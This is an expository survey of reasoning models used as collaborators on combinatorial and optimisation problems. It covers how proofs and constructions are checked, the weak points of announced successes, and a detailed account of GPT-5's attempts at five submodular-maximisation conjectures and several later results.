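# Frontier reasoning models as research collaborators on combinatorial and optimisation problems

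## Problems, models and kinds of evidence

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Since 2025, mathematicians and computer scientists have been giving such models open problems, questions with no published answer, and writing up the results. Much of this work concerns combinatorics, the study of discrete structures such as sets, graphs and arrangements of points, and some concerns optimisation, the search for the best choice among many.

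Combinatorics has more papers that disclose an AI contribution to the mathematics than any other mathematical field. For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) used an OpenAI model to read the 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the discipline's main preprint server between March 1 and August 20, 2026. They found 1,712 papers that disclosed such a contribution. Of these, 397 were in combinatorics, almost 12% of all combinatorics papers, and 73 were in optimisation and control, just under 3% of that field's papers. The counts exclude papers with undisclosed AI use, so the real shares are probably higher.

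### Two kinds of problem, four forms of answer

A combinatorial problem is to determine which arrangements of discrete objects exist, or how large or small they can be. A small example is to find four different positive whole numbers such that no two selections from them have the same total, while keeping the largest number as small as possible. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 meet the condition on totals, because each total from 0 to 15 comes from exactly one selection. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also meet it, and their largest is 7 rather than 8.

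In 1931 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who went on to pose well over a thousand such questions, considered *n* numbers instead of four. He conjectured that the largest, *N*, must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in 2026.

An optimisation problem specifies which choices are allowed and how to score them, and the goal is to find the choice with the best score. Suppose a district can pay for two clinics and has three possible sites. Site A would serve villages 1, 2, 3 and 4, site B villages 1, 2 and 5, and site C villages 3, 4 and 6. The best pair is B and C, which together serve all six villages. Site B adds three villages if it is chosen first, but only one if A has already been chosen. Scores in many optimisation problems behave this way. A function on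 sets is called submodular if the gain from adding an element never grows as the set gets larger. Formally, *f*(*S*) + *f*(*T*) ≥ *f*(*S* ∪ *T*) + *f*(*S* ∩ *T*) for all sets *S* and *T*.

An answer to either kind of problem usually takes one of four forms. A construction is an explicit object that shows something is possible, such as the set {3, 5, 6, 7}. A counterexample is an explicit object that shows a conjecture is false. The same set is a counterexample to the conjecture that the largest of four such numbers must be at least 8.

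A bound is a limit that no object can pass, and it needs a proof. The subset-sum problem has a lower bound with a short proof. The *n* numbers allow 2ⁿ selections, and their totals are all different whole numbers between 0 and *nN*. There are only *nN* + 1 such whole numbers, so 2ⁿ ≤ *nN* + 1, and *N* is at least (2ⁿ − 1)/*n*. Erdős and Leo Moser later raised this lower bound to a constant times 2ⁿ/√*n*.

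The remaining form is an algorithm with an approximation guarantee, a proved bound on how far the algorithm's answer can fall short of the best one. A greedy rule for the clinics picks at each step the site that adds the most villages. It picks A first, then B or C, which adds one more village, and ends with five villages out of six. By a classical theorem, this rule reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, of the best possible score if the score is submodular, starts at zero and never falls when an element is added, and the only constraint is a limit on the number of elements.

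### How hard each form is to check

A program can check a construction regardless of how it was found. For example, a Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. None with 668 rows was known until August 12, 2026, when Levent Alpöge and two colleagues announced one that they had found with the help of Anthropic's model Claude (Liu 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). A computer can check it in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

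Counterexamples are just as easy to test when the conjecture concerns single objects. A single set cannot refute Erdős's conjecture on subset sums, however, because the conjecture allows any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and a smaller fraction would still be consistent with the set. A disproof needs sets that achieve arbitrarily small fractions, and a proof that they do. Adamczewski and Bloom point out another limit of testing by program, which is that it can confirm an object somebody exhibits but cannot show that no such object exists.

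Bounds and approximation guarantees cover infinitely many cases, so checking one means checking its proof. If the proof is in ordinary prose, an expert has to read it, which is slow. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 five conjectures about submodular functions. Its two failed proofs looked convincing until detailed examination revealed deep flaws. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished problems from their own research, needed 30 referees for 39 submissions in its second round.

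Proofs can instead be written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, but they can be much longer than prose proofs. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances in May 2026 with an 18-page prose proof, while the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of the extra length came from one deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. Lean proofs are far shorter when the library already contains the prerequisites. The proof-writing system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) needed only 3,988 lines for another Erdős problem, number 1196.

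Even with a Lean certificate, people must still judge whether the formal statement matches the original question, and they must understand the argument. Liu records a dispute over whether the two matched after OpenAI released a Lean-checked result on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, holds that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even after formal verification.

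Benchmarks of open problems differ partly because their answers are checked in different ways. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) lists some that use a program to test a formula, bound or construction, and others that state each conjecture in Lean so that a computer can check a proof.

### What a reasoning model does with a prompt

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Software draws a token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Because the draw is random, two runs on the same prompt can end in different answers. A reasoning model works the same way but writes out its working at length before the answer. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how the company used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train its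 model o1 to split a problem into smaller steps and correct its own errors. GPT-5 spent 2 minutes and 49 seconds on its working for the first of Feldman and Karbasi's conjectures.

In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao tried o1 on a problem in complex analysis. He compared the experience to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The model reached a correct solution only after many hints and did not come up with the key ideas.

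That judgement is now out of date. By July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people working closely with them, solved dozens of open problems in the second half of 2026. On November 20 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers.

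How much a model achieves depends partly on how people use it. The prompter is the person who chooses the problem and writes the instructions. In single-shot use, the prompter sends one prompt and the model gives one answer, with no feedback from a person or a checking program. Feldman and Karbasi worked this way, attaching one or two relevant papers to each prompt. In a multi-turn dialogue, the prompter replies to the model's answers with corrections, questions or new directions.

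A prover–verifier discussion runs without a person. One model call writes a proof, another criticises it and the first revises. Liu describes one such system, Rethlas, in which the critic starts from a blank context so that the prover's reasoning cannot influence it, and the loop ends only when the critic finds no errors or gaps. Some hobbyists run a similar loop by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Liam Price, who left university before finishing a degree, pastes a chatbot's solution into a fresh chat to have it checked, and repeats this until the solution seems to hold.

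The software that runs such loops is part of the harness, which is everything around a model that gives it tools, memory, budgets and a procedure to follow. An ordinary chat window with web search is a simple harness. A specialised one can matter a good deal. In one of Liu's comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its strongest web setting gave an incomplete answer to a question about polynomials attached to matroids (structures that generalise linear independence), while Rethlas, running GPT-5.6 Sol, found a counterexample in just under five hours. Liu helped to build Rethlas and chose which cases to present, so the comparison doesn't show how often a specialised harness makes such a difference.

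### Where a person can enter

Even results announced as autonomous usually involve some human input. Someone chose the problem, and often its wording too. Erdős left some of his questions ambiguous, and Thomas Bloom, the Manchester mathematician who catalogues them online, had to work out the most sensible version of each. Someone may also have given the model papers, which can narrow its search to the right technique before it starts.

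Steering can be as slight as a change of tone. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who works with Price, told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if the prompt called it unsolved, so the pair began "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". Correcting the model is a heavier intervention, because a prompter who points to the faulty step has already done part of the mathematics.

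Checking and writing come last and are easy to overlook. Price does not have the training to verify the proofs and relies on mathematicians whom Barreto finds. Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's site, simplifies and generalises ideas from a model, so the published proof is easier to read than the model's. Humans and the model together prepared the manuscripts for the ten new Astra results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

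### Five weaknesses of announced successes

Tao argued in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that most of the evidence about AI and research mathematics had not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom sort his complaints into four categories: unreported failures, undisclosed costs, unclear human guidance and contamination. They add a fifth complaint, the lack of comparison across models.

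People announce successes but tend not to report failures, so outsiders usually can't calculate a success rate. Willison (2026) remarked of Astra's ten results that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Even when the number of attempts is known, it may be the wrong denominator. In early 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran its system on 700 conjectures that Bloom's catalogue listed as open, and reported four new solutions and nine older ones that the system had found in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, because it counts retrieval as solving and depends on the catalogue's "open" labels being correct. The same caution applies to the survey by Jin and colleagues, which lists 71% of its named open problems as fully resolved, because researchers rarely write papers about failed attempts.

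Companies have since disclosed somewhat more. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and said it had attempted about 4,000 problems, though Liu notes that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release.

Costs are often not reported, and a figure without context can mislead. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed for Astra's ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Its wording could mean the total for all ten, but Willison took it to mean the cost of each. Either way, the figure excludes failed attempts.

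Human guidance is the hardest part of these projects to reconstruct afterwards. Many involve skilled mathematicians, and without the full prompts and replies, a reader cannot tell whether the model found the key idea or a person supplied it.

Contamination occurs when the text a model was trained on contains a problem's solution, or much of it. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced that a model had solved Erdős Problem 333 on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese Olympiad selection test. Adamczewski and Bloom treat contamination as a matter of degree, ranging from reproducing a known proof to recombining known techniques, as much human research does.

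The fifth weakness is that nobody runs different models on the same problems, so readers cannot tell from the announcements which model is better or when models first became able to prove a given result.

### What each kind of evidence can show

In an expert trial with a minimal prompt, specialists write questions in their own field, give a model almost no help and check every line of the answer. Feldman and Karbasi printed their prompts and reported failures as well as successes, which addresses two weaknesses of such trials. They tested one model on five conjectures, each of which they had expected a strong student to settle within a day, and they could not rule out that one of the conjectures had already appeared in print. A trial like this can show in detail where a proof fails, but it cannot give a success rate for problems that other people would choose.

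Benchmarks run without human help fix the problems, the budget and the harness in advance. This removes every weakness except contamination, and choosing open problems largely removes that too. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt each at the same 68 Lean statements, with a limit of $300 per attempt. One model solved two and the others solved none. Such a score depends on the harness and the budget as well as the model. A model that finds the right argument but cannot write it in Lean scores nothing for it, and the benchmark does not measure what a mathematician and a model might do together.

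Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls a conjecture that a model settles with little steering an "existence proof". If the solution is correct and new, it shows that a model can do this at least once, however many failures there are elsewhere. Estimating how often this happens, and how much it costs, requires data on attempts that usually stay private.

Documented dialogues give the closest view of the collaboration, because a reader can see who supplied an idea and who caught an error. They are also the most selective of the four kinds of evidence, because a conversation that led nowhere seldom becomes a paper. Prompters almost never rerun a conversation without their corrections to see whether the model needed them.

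## Experts' conjectures given to GPT-5 with a minimal prompt

In September 2025, Moran Feldman of the University of Haifa and Amin Karbasi of Cisco Foundation AI published a trial of GPT-5 that they called the Gödel Test. The test is whether a model can prove unpublished conjectures that a trained person would find easy. Feldman and Karbasi took the five conjectures in the trial from their own field, the maximisation of submodular functions.

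Feldman and Karbasi described each problem in a paragraph, attached the papers it grew out of, and did not tell GPT-5 what answer they expected. For each of the first four problems, they had a conjecture and a plausible way to prove it. For Problem 5, they assumed that a known method would carry over. They published each answer with a list of its errors.

| Problem | Task | Papers attached | Thinking time | Outcome |
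|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maximise the sum of a monotone and a non-monotone function over a convex region | 1 | 2 min 49 s | Expected constants, small slips |
| 2 | Come close to the best value under a p-system constraint by exceeding the constraint | 2 | 2 min 57 s | Valid bound that differs from the authors' conjecture, one false inequality |
| 3 | Maximise a weakly DR-submodular function over a convex region | 1 | 1 min 47 s, then 4 min 32 s | Expected guarantee, small slips |
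| 4 | Maximise a partly monotone, weakly submodular function with a limit on set size | 2 | 2 min 52 s, then 11 min 44 s | Known results restated, then a wrong proof |
| 5 | Maximise a monotone, weakly submodular function under two matroid constraints | 1 | 10 min 43 s | Expected algorithm, wrong proof |

The prompts contained no proof ideas, but some narrowed the task a good deal. The prompt for Problem 1 specified the algorithm to analyse, the form of the guarantee and the goal of making the constants as large as possible. The prompt for Problem 2 also specified the form of the answer. Problems 3 and 4 each needed a second prompt, so the trial was not strictly single-shot. Neither second prompt pointed to an error or suggested a method.

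### Problem 1: a sum of two functions

In Problem 1, the choice is a list of amounts between 0 and 1 instead of a set, so an item can be partly chosen. A function of these amounts is DR-submodular (DR stands for diminishing returns) if the rate of gain from raising any amount never increases as the amounts grow. The score is *F* = *G* + *H*, where *G* and *H* are both non-negative and DR-submodular. *G* is also monotone, meaning it never falls when an amount rises, but *H* need not be.

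The goal is to guarantee that *F*(*x*) ≥ α*G*(*o*) + β*H*(*o*), minus an error that vanishes as the algorithm takes smaller steps, where *x* is the algorithm's output and *o* is the best allowed point. Feldman and Karbasi expected α = 1 − 1/*e*, about 0.63, and β = 1/*e*, about 0.37. GPT-5 obtained these constants by adapting the proof in the attached paper, which treats the sum of a submodular and a concave function.

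GPT-5's errors were minor. It cited a "standard mask bound", a name neither researcher had heard, although the bound was correct. It used an inequality that holds only while the amounts are at most 1, without checking that condition, which does hold at that point. To justify β with step size ε, the proof needs (1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1) ≥ 1/*e*, but GPT-5 quoted the similar fact that (1 − ε)^(1/ε) ≤ 1/*e*. For ε = 0.1, the first quantity is 0.387 and the second is 0.349, while 1/*e* is 0.368. Correcting that one line repairs the proof.

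Feldman and Karbasi also called the answer lazy. It skipped the steps that carry over unchanged from the attached paper and kept that paper's general notation where the new problem allowed something simpler.

### Problem 2: repeated greedy on a p-system

A *p*-system is a family of allowed sets in which every subset of an allowed set is also allowed. In addition, among the allowed sets within any group of elements to which no other element of the group can be added, the largest is at most *p* times the size of the smallest. When *p* = 1, the family is a matroid.

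A matching is a set of links in a network, no two of which share an endpoint. Matchings form a 2-system. For example, if three links join four points in a row, the middle link alone is a matching that cannot be extended, and so are the two outer links together. The ratio of their sizes is 2.

The question was how few allowed sets an algorithm can combine, exceeding the constraint if necessary, to collect at least 1 − ε of the value of the best single allowed set. The value function is monotone and submodular. One pass of the greedy rule, restricted to allowed additions, collects at least 1/(*p* + 1) of the best value. GPT-5 proposed repeating the pass, each time counting only the value that new elements add to those already collected.

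Let *V* be the value of the best allowed set and *f*(*S*) the value collected so far. Adding the best set to *S* would bring the total to at least *V*, because the score never falls. The best set would therefore add at least *V* − *f*(*S*), and the next greedy pass gains at least 1/(*p* + 1) of that amount. Each round shrinks the gap to *V* to at most *p*/(*p* + 1) of its previous size, so after ℓ rounds the gap is at most (*p*/(*p* + 1))^ℓ times *V*.

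For *p* = 2 the remaining gap, as a share of *V*, is at most 0.667 after one round, then 0.444, 0.296, 0.198, 0.132 and 0.088. Reaching 90% of the best value, which means ε = 0.1, therefore takes six rounds by this proof. In general the number of rounds is the logarithm of 1/ε to base 1 + 1/*p*, rounded up. Feldman and Karbasi had conjectured the logarithm to base *p* + 1, which gives three rounds for *p* = 2. The two formulas give these numbers of rounds for ε = 0.1:

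| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 | *p* = 3 | *p* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' conjecture, base *p* + 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5's bound, base 1 + 1/*p* | 4 | 6 | 9 | 22 |

The formulas agree at *p* = 1, where both bases equal 2, so that case, already settled in one of the two attached papers, could not show which generalisation was right.

The conjecture is wrong because the required number of rounds cannot fall as *p* grows. A larger *p* permits more kinds of constraint, and every matroid is also a 2-system and a 9-system, so any number of rounds that suffices for all 9-systems also suffices for all matroids.

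The last column shows that the conjecture contradicts a known result. One greedy pass returns an allowed set, so the conjecture would guarantee 90% of the best value without exceeding the constraint. This would have to hold even for the simplest matroid constraint, a limit on the number of elements. George Nemhauser and Laurence Wolsey proved in 1978 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, in that case.

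Feldman and Karbasi say that GPT-5's bound refuted their conjecture. Strictly speaking, a proof that six rounds are enough does not rule out that three are enough, and GPT-5 never saw the conjecture. Its answer led them to re-examine their formula, and they then agreed that the excess should grow with *p*.

The proof contains one false step. To show that the final gap is small enough, GPT-5 wrote a chain of inequalities that passes through *e* raised to the power −ℓ/(*p* + 1). With *p* = 2, ε = 0.1 and six rounds, the chain reads

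gap ≤ 0.088 ≤ 0.135 ≤ 0.1,

and its last inequality is false. The middle term is unnecessary, because 0.088 is already below 0.1. The detour would have worked with seven rounds, for which the middle term is 0.097.

### Problem 3: a weaker form of diminishing returns

The other three problems relax submodularity. A monotone function is γ-weakly submodular, for γ between 0 and 1, if the gains from adding each of several elements alone to a set always total at least γ times the gain from adding them all together. When γ = 1, the function is submodular. If two elements are worth 1 each alone and 4 together, γ is at most 1/2.

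Problem 3 uses the continuous version of this condition. Feldman and Karbasi expected a guarantee of 1 − *e*^(−γ), and GPT-5 found it. The algorithm starts at zero and takes *K* small steps, each towards the allowed point with the highest predicted rate of gain. Weak DR-submodularity ensures that each step closes at least a fraction γ/*K* of the remaining gap, apart from a small error. Ignoring that error, the gap after *K* steps is at most (1 − γ/*K*)^*K* of the best value, which is at most *e*^(−γ). For γ = 1/2, this guarantees about 39% of the best value.

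GPT-5 assumed that if a point is in the allowed region, so is every point with smaller amounts. The same assumption appears in some published work, but the proof never uses it. The first answer also left out so many steps that even experts found it hard to follow, so Feldman and Karbasi sent a second prompt: "Provide the full proof."

GPT-5 then spent 4 minutes 32 seconds on the problem, up from 1 minute 47 seconds, and derived the central inequality that it had previously only asserted. The guarantee stayed the same. The longer proof followed the attached paper even more closely and used its variable step sizes, switching to equal steps only at the end. GPT-5 also made some new slips. It was inconsistent about whether the steps add up to 1, and it claimed that the function is zero at the starting point because it is never negative. That doesn't follow, but the proof needs only that the value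 there is not negative.

### Problem 4: an argument that needs full submodularity

Problem 4 concerns a function that is weakly submodular and only partly monotone. Adding elements may lower its value, but never below a fraction *m* of what it was. The only constraint is a limit of *k* elements. One attached paper covers weak submodularity without the parameter *m*, and the other covers *m* for submodular functions. Feldman and Karbasi wanted a guarantee for functions with both properties.

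GPT-5's first answer only listed known guarantees: γ/*e* if *m* is ignored, 1 − *e*^(−γ) if *m* = 1, and *m*(1 − 1/*e*) + (1 − *m*)/*e* if γ = 1. Feldman and Karbasi then repeated the problem and asked for an algorithm "whose guarantees improve smoothly with m and γ", with a full proof.

GPT-5 produced *m*(1 − *e*^(−γ)) + (1 − *m*)γ/*e* after nearly 12 minutes. The formula looks right because it matches the known results at extreme values of *m* or γ. For *m* = γ = 1/2 it gives 0.289, compared with 0.184 from γ/*e*. But the proof is wrong, so whether the formula is true remains open.

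One error is in a step the whole proof depends on. The algorithm is randomised, and the proof must show that adding its current set *D* to the best set *O* does not lose too much value. GPT-5 claimed that if each element outside *O* belongs to *D* with probability at most *q*, then the expected value of *O* ∪ *D* is at least (1 − (1 − *m*)*q*) times *f*(*O*).

For submodular functions this is a theorem, and its proof uses the Lovász extension. Given a probability for each element, draw one random number between 0 and 1 and include every element whose probability is at least that number. The Lovász extension is the function's average value on the resulting set. The possible sets are nested, since a smaller draw only adds elements.

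When two sets *A* and *B* overlap without one containing the other, replacing them with their union and intersection leaves every element's probability unchanged. By submodularity, *f*(*A*) + *f*(*B*) ≥ *f*(*A* ∪ *B*) + *f*(*A* ∩ *B*), so the replacement cannot raise the expected value of *f*. Enough replacements turn any random set into the nested version, so the Lovász extension is a lower bound on the expected value of *f* on any random set with the same probabilities.

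Here, the elements of *O* have probability 1 and the others have probability at most *q*. A draw above *q* gives exactly *O*. Any other draw gives a set that contains *O* and is worth at least *m* times *f*(*O*). Averaging the two cases gives the claimed inequality.

A weakly submodular function need not satisfy the inequality that justifies the replacement. Suppose {*o*} has value 1, the sets {*o*, *a*}, {*o*, *b*} and {*o*, *a*, *b*} have value 0.5, and every set without *o* has value 0. Here *m* = 1/2. The function is also 1/2-weakly submodular under the definition for non-monotone functions, under which the separate losses can total up to 1/γ times the joint loss. Adding *a* or *b* alone to {*o*} loses 0.5, and adding both also loses 0.5, so the separate losses total twice the joint loss.

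Let *D* be {*a*} or {*b*} with equal chance, so *q* = 1/2. The value of {*o*} ∪ *D* is always 0.5, but GPT-5's inequality would make the average at least 0.75. The replacement step fails because {*o*, *a*} and {*o*, *b*} are worth 1 in total, while their union and intersection are worth 1.5 in total. GPT-5 correctly stated the inequality for submodular functions, then applied it to a weakly submodular one.

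Feldman and Karbasi also found that GPT-5 dropped a factor smaller than 1 from a lower bound, which makes the bound look better than it is, and that it tried to defend a doubtful inequality with an argument about a different one.

### Problem 5: two matroids at once

In Problem 5, the chosen set must satisfy two matroid constraints, and the function is monotone and γ-weakly submodular. Karbasi, Feldman and Lin Chen proved a guarantee of (1 + 1/γ)^(−2) for one matroid in 2018. In each round, their algorithm finds the set whose elements have the largest sum of individual gains, then picks one of those elements at random. GPT-5 proposed the natural extension to two matroids, which Feldman and Karbasi also had in mind, and claimed a guarantee of (γ/(γ + 2))². For γ = 1 that is 1/9, compared with 1/4 for one matroid.

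The analysis tracks a reserve, the part of the best solution that could still join the chosen set. Each new element forces at most one element out of the reserve with one matroid, but can force out two with two matroids, one for each constraint. In the row of three links, for example, matchings obey two matroid constraints, and choosing the middle link rules out both outer ones.

GPT-5's definitions can remove two elements from the reserve in a round, but its calculations assume that only one is removed. If the best solution has ten elements, GPT-5 calculated that five would remain in the reserve after five rounds, but there may be none. It also calculated the chance that a given element leaves the reserve in a round as one divided by the number of elements left, but the chance can be twice that. The estimate of how much value survives depends on these figures, so the proof does not establish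 the guarantee.

The algorithm as GPT-5 wrote it can also run out of elements to add before its last round. GPT-5 claimed in a remark that another technique would give a better result, but as far as Feldman and Karbasi know, nobody has established that technique for weakly submodular functions.

After studying the answer, the experts still think an interesting guarantee may be provable for this algorithm, but they no longer have a clear conjecture. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes the question as a new open problem that emerged from the test.

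### How far five answers go

Feldman and Karbasi conclude that GPT-5 does well when a single line of argument is enough, and that combining ideas from different papers is a main obstacle. The evidence for the second conclusion is thin. They attached two papers to Problem 2, which GPT-5 nearly solved, and only one to Problem 5. Problem 5 was also hard for the two experts, so GPT-5 may have failed more because the question was difficult than because it had trouble combining sources. Only Problem 4 supports the second conclusion well, because there GPT-5 applied a result from one paper in a setting where the result does not hold.

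They tested no other model and guessed that comparable models would perform similarly. Later results on textbook exercises suggest larger differences. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 253 exercises from a graduate textbook on randomised algorithms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 66% of them, Gemini 3 Pro 62%, GPT-5 47% and Grok 4 33%. Textbook exercises have known solutions, so this ranking may not hold for new conjectures.

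The problems were also custom-made. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* distinguishes conjectures that researchers write to test a system from conjectures already in the literature. A conjecture written as a test may be unsolved only because nobody had posed it before, and the researchers who write it choose how hard it is.

### Fifty small problems

In October 2025 the computer scientist Václav Rozhoň gave GPT-5 about 50 open problems posed by other people, with only the statement of each and perhaps a generic instruction to act as a research mathematician. He considered a few of the answers nontrivial and published two, both in combinatorics. GPT-5 wrote everything in them except the problem statements.

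The first problem builds on a recent paper, which proved that every tiling in a certain class of polygonal tilings is weakly periodic, meaning that it splits into finitely many pieces that each repeat regularly. Rozhoň asked whether each tiling must also repeat regularly as a whole, and GPT-5 found one that does not.

The other problem came from a problem booklet for an annual retreat of combinatorics researchers at Charles University in Prague. It concerns functions *f* and *g* that send each element of a set to two different places, where every place receives at most *n* elements under at least one of them. A known theorem divides the set into 2*n* + 1 parts so that, within each part, no place receives elements under both functions. The booklet asked whether 2*n* + 1 parts are still enough for *k* functions. GPT-5 gave a construction that needs at least *kn* parts. For three functions and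 *n* = 2, that is at least six parts, which is more than 2*n* + 1 = 5.

Rozhoň published two successes out of about 50 problems, so the success rate was at least roughly 4% on the problems he happened to choose. He presented them as barely open. Someone in the field had wondered about each of the two he published, and Rozhoň was sure that person could have answered it with more time. Both solutions rest on explicit examples, unlike the approximation proofs in the Gödel Test.

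### An inequality about trees

A month later, GPT-5 settled an older question, this time using a more elaborate setup. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) collects case studies from several sciences, most of them about people working interactively with the model. In one experiment, Sébastien Bubeck, Mark Sellke and Steven Yin of OpenAI asked GPT-5 to prove an inequality that Bubeck had worked on since 2013.

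It concerns trees, which are connected networks without loops. A tree with five points is either a star with four arms, a path, or a Y shape with arms of lengths 1, 1 and 2. Let *S*, *P* and *Y* be the number of times each shape occurs inside a larger tree. In a tree whose centre has three neighbours, each with two further neighbours, *S* = 0, *P* = 12 and *Y* = 12.

Bubeck and Nati Linial had conjectured an infinite list of inequalities between these counts, which would have determined the proportions possible in large trees. A follow-up paper proved the first, *Y* ≤ 9*S* + *P* + 6, and disproved all the others except the second. The second is that 29*Y* − 42*P* − 144*S* never exceeds some fixed number, whatever the tree.

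The OpenAI team used GPT-5 inside a harness built for mathematical research, without web search. They first asked it to prove the known inequality, without specifying the constant 6. They then put the resulting proof into the prompt and asked the model to prove or disprove the open inequality. It proved that 29*Y* − 42*P* − 144*S* is at most 504.

To prove the known inequality, GPT-5 wrote each count as a sum over the points of the tree. For a point with *d* neighbours, let *A* = (*d* − 1)(*d* − 2)/2, and let *T* be the number of points two steps away. Then, summing over all points, *Y* is the sum of *AT*, and *S* is the sum of the number of ways to choose four of the *d* neighbours.

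After some rearrangement, *Y* − 9*S* − *P* becomes a sum of four kinds of term. Terms of the first kind cancel in pairs along the links of the tree. The second and third kinds are never positive, because expressions such as (*T* − *A* − 2)(*T* − *A* − 3) cannot be negative when *T* and *A* are whole numbers. The fourth kind is 6 − 3*d* for each point. A tree with *n* points has *n* − 1 links, so the values of *d* add up to 2(*n* − 1), and these last terms add up to 6*n* − 6(*n* − 1) = 6.

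The earlier human proof is four pages of calculation with several cases, and GPT-5's is a page and a half. GPT-5 is unlikely to have copied the earlier proof, since the two proofs differ and the model had no web search.

Bubeck and colleagues state that the model needed no human input beyond the two requests, but people rejected a few incorrect proofs and chose to begin with the known inequality. The team does not describe the harness in detail, so readers cannot tell how much it contributed. They had earlier tried the same harness on a few Erdős problems without success.

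### Newer models and the two failed problems

GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) introduced a stronger model in December 2025. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that by 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory. GPT-5's failures on Problems 4 and 5 in the summer of 2025 are therefore weak evidence about current models.

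There seem to be no published attempts at either problem with a newer model. Related work supports the view that Problem 5 is harder than it looked. *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (Feldman and Ward, 2026) studies the ordinary greedy rule with a single matroid, a case that the source paper for Problem 5 had left open. It proves that for every γ below 1, the rule's guarantee falls towards zero as the number of elements grows.

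In their example, two special elements exclude each other. The greedy rule takes the one that is worth twice as much as anything else at the start, and so can't take the other, which would have made the rest of the set far more valuable. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) then determined the greedy rule's worst-case guarantee up to a constant factor in *When Weak Submodularity Meets Matroids*. For a fixed γ below 1, the guarantee falls in proportion to 1/√*r*, where *r* is the size of the largest allowed sets. The randomised algorithm in Problem 5 keeps a constant guarantee for one matroid, but neither paper settles the case of two matroids.

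Newer models have contributed to neighbouring questions. *Submodular Maximization over Bipartite Perfect Matchings and Matroid Intersection Bases* (2026) credits GPT with most of the work of finding a theorem that simplified one of its proofs. Feldman himself has published a larger result of this kind with Alan Kuhnle. Their *Stronger Hardness for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2026) lowered the upper bound on what any efficient algorithm can guarantee for submodular functions that need not be monotone, from about 0.478 to 8/17, about 0.471. The old bound had stood for 15 years, and experts had taken an earlier result by Feldman and Kuhnle as evidence that it could not be improved.

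The proof needs an example with many interchangeable elements, where any solution that treats them all alike is worth at most about 8/17 of the best solution. A general theorem then turns this ratio into a limit on algorithms. GPT-5.6 Sol found the example during a long automated run in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, after trying several other routes and ruling most of them out. Feldman and Kuhnle checked the mathematics and wrote the paper without AI help. Concurrent work by Vaneet Aggarwal on a related problem implies a slightly lower limit, about 0.4704.

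## One attempt, repeated attempts and revision on known theorems

GPT-5 had only one or two tries at each problem in the Gödel Test, so it is unclear whether fresh attempts or criticism would have led to correct proofs in the two cases where it failed. Testing this requires many problems, several runs on each and consistent marking. In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on 398 theorems.

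The 398 theorems, all already proved, come from papers at two 2026 conferences, STOC (theory of computing) and COLT (theory of machine learning), 138 papers in total. Most concern how much time or data a task requires. Optimisation accounts for 52, and 144 fall into a mixed group that includes graph algorithms and coding theory.

### From published theorem to test problem

Claude Opus 4.8 picked one to four main theorems from each paper. A theorem rarely makes sense outside its paper, so the model also helped to add the definitions, assumptions and notation each one relies on. The procedure removes the paper's own lemmas, because a well-chosen lemma can supply much of a proof. The prover has no internet access but can consult earlier papers that the source cites. Yang and colleagues read 61 of the finished statements, including 21 they had used to develop the procedure, and judged the other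 40 faithful and complete.

Many theorems name the paper's own algorithm, which would give away the hard part. The procedure therefore deletes the algorithm and rewrites the theorem to claim only that some algorithm with the stated guarantee exists.

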